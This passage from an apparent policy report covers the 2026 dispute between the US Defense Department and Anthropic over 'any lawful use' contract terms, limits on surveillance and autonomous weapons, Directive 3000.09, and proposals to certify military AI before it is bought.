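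The strategy also directed officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and already supplied the department. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The department replied that it had no plans to use AI in these ways but that a supplier could not restrict lawful military operations.

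After Anthropic refused a final demand in late February 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. An appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation in April.

Think-tank analysts had made similar arguments about reliability, but the dispute was mainly about who may set the limits. The analysts assumed that the department would set them through directives, testing and senior review. Amodei had a similar concern about machine failures but tried to address it through a contract. Allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the government's own rules, and Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them.

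The directive remained in effect at least into early 2026, despite the change of emphasis. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and the contract language it published refers to the January 2023 version and its testing requirements. However, the department can revise or waive those requirements without a vote in Congress, which makes them easier to change than requirements in a law.

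Some of the older proposals had still not been adopted by April 2026. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* called for certification of military AI before the government awards a contract. Developers would have to document their tests, training data, suitable uses and known failure modes. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended similar documentation in 2019, and in 2021 Stumborg and colleagues had wanted contracts to include measurable safety requirements.

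Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a reason to emphasize gaps in current policy, but its proposal identifies a practical weakness in relying only on senior review and human judgment. Once a system is in the field, an operator can do little about poor training data or a hidden flaw. If the department learns how the system fails only after buying it, it must either pay for a correction or accept the risk.
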